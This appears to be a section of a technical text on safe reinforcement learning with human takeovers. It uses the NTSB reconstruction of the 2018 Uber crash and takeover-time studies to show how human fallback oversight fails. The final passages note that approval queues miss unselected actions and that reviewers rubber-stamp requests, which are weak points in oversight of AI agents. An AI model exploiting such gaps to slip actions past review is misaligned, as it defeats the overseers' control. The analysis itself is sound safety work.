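WHIRL, like most systems that learn from human takeovers, assumes that a person will notice danger in time to prevent it. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how that assumption can fail. On the evening of March 18, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car combined a machine forecast with a human fallback, though it had not learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

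### From first detection to impact

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second). An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still | None |
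| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
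| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn ahead. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

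### Why the forecast failed

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, and the software tracked her until the crash, but it failed to predict where she would go. It predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, but discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

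A longer look-ahead horizon would not have helped, because the predicted paths contained no collision. A filter like UNISafe would treat the uncertainty shown by the changing classifications as a danger. In Uber's software, the changes made the danger harder to detect, because each one restarted the forecast without the history that showed Herzberg moving across the road.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact.

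### A second without braking

The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave no alert when that second began. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed only if this could still prevent the collision.

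Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. According to police tests, it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop. Full braking at once might just have prevented the crash, and would at least have made the impact much slower. One second later, the car had less than 4 metres left, and full braking would only have slowed it to about 36 mph by impact.

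Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. The radars of the two systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Model predictive shielding uses its automatic fallback while the car can still stop. In an emergency, Uber's design withheld the automatic fallback and relied on a person to respond in the time left, without alerting that person.

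### What an attentive operator could have done

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have noticed Herzberg by the time the car came out of a curve, 74 metres away and 3.9 seconds before impact. That driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds. The 1.9-second figure is cautious, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact without braking. A car braking to a stop covers about half the distance it would cover in the same time without braking, so the driver had about 2.7 seconds. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

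### How long people take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of takeover times. It combines 520 average times from 129 studies, measured from an alert or a critical event to the driver's first action. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

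Comparisons within studies show what makes a difference:

- Holding a device, such as a phone, added 1.33 seconds.
- Having more time available added 1.35 seconds, so some slow responses reflect a lack of urgency rather than a lack of ability.
- Drivers were 1 second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment.
- A sound or vibration made them 1.41 seconds faster than a visual alert alone, although only a few studies tested this.

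Having any alert saved 0.58 seconds on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (2025), which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger effect, a 65 percent reduction. But an alert has to come early enough for the driver to respond. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two real cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving their lane.

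An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. The articles recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning. On average, drivers take over in 2.65 seconds, which leaves them 6 more seconds. Much longer warnings can be counterproductive because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

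The danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 16,446 takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. The time to collision is how long the vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

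### What the response time adds to the look-ahead

At 20 metres per second, a car travels 20t metres before braking starts if the person takes t seconds to respond. If the car then brakes at 9 metres per second squared, it needs another 20²/(2 × 9) ≈ 22 metres and 20/9 ≈ 2.2 seconds to stop. The total distance is therefore about 20t + 22 metres, and the look-ahead horizon has to cover about t + 2.2 seconds.

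| Response time | Distance before braking | Total distance | Look-ahead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds (automatic braking) | 0 m | 22 m | 2.2 seconds |
| 1 second | 20 m | 42 m | 3.2 seconds |
| 2.72 seconds (average) | 54 m | 77 m | 4.9 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | 122 m | 7.2 seconds |

As with MBHI's puck, a forecast that assumes constant speed can be shorter, in this case by about a second.

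With the average response time, the car needs 77 metres to stop, slightly more than the 74 metres from which an attentive driver in Tempe would have seen Herzberg. Someone watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber's rules required, would probably respond faster than average, but the margin was still small.

With a human fallback, the world model must also predict much further ahead. At ten decisions a second, the average human response time raises the horizon from about 22 steps to 49. If errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, as in the first section's example, the worst-case error becomes about 140 times larger, so a forecast that is good enough for automatic braking can be useless for warning a person.

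### Watching for something that rarely happens

The calculation assumes that the person responds at all. The NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, in which people become worse at monitoring a system that usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring. People detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails, so improving the automation can make its human supervisor worse at noticing when it fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode.

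The evidence is less clear on how partial automation affects drivers' mental workload, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings as mixed. Giving the operator more to do is not a reliable remedy. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped using a second operator and gave the driver that person's task of recording unusual events. The NTSB criticized this change because it increased the demands on the driver and removed someone who might have noticed the danger.

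Safe reinforcement learning creates the same conditions when it succeeds. Once HIRL's Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, a person would have had to watch for about 22 hours to see it try to enter again. A good automatic check would make the wait longer, because the person would only have to catch the dangers it missed.

Researchers know much less about how often people miss such events than about how fast they respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported averages leave out drivers who never reacted, and that nearly all the studies used simulators. Wang and Zhou's recordings contain only takeovers that happened. Neither source can therefore supply the chance that an agent attempts something undesired and the person doesn't intervene, which is the number that matters most in Peng and colleagues' bound on violations.

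After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, the cars also had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the live monitoring begin to address the problem. Detecting that someone has looked away is easier than detecting that someone is looking at the road without paying attention.

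### Tasks that can wait for an answer

The time limit matters less when the task is slow. A robot arm that moves at 1 centimetre per second travels less than 3 centimetres during an average takeover, compared with 54 metres for the car. There is no time limit if the program can pause the task without making anything worse, as in a grid world or an Atari game.

A car moving at 20 metres per second can't pause while a person decides what to do, but an automatic fallback can stop it first. The look-ahead then has to cover only the time the fallback needs to stop the car. This works only where stopping is safe, which it may not be on a motorway.

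Software agents can often use asynchronous approval. An agent that wants to delete files or send a payment can leave the request in a queue overnight for a person to review, provided that nothing happens until someone approves it. The program should check the situation again just before it acts, because an approval given in the evening may no longer be appropriate in the morning.

Waiting for human approval slows training. If a person took 0.8 seconds to approve each of 10 million actions, the reviews would take about 93 days without a break. The system therefore has to select which actions need approval, and any dangerous action it fails to select goes ahead without review. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless requests may approve a dangerous one without reading it.
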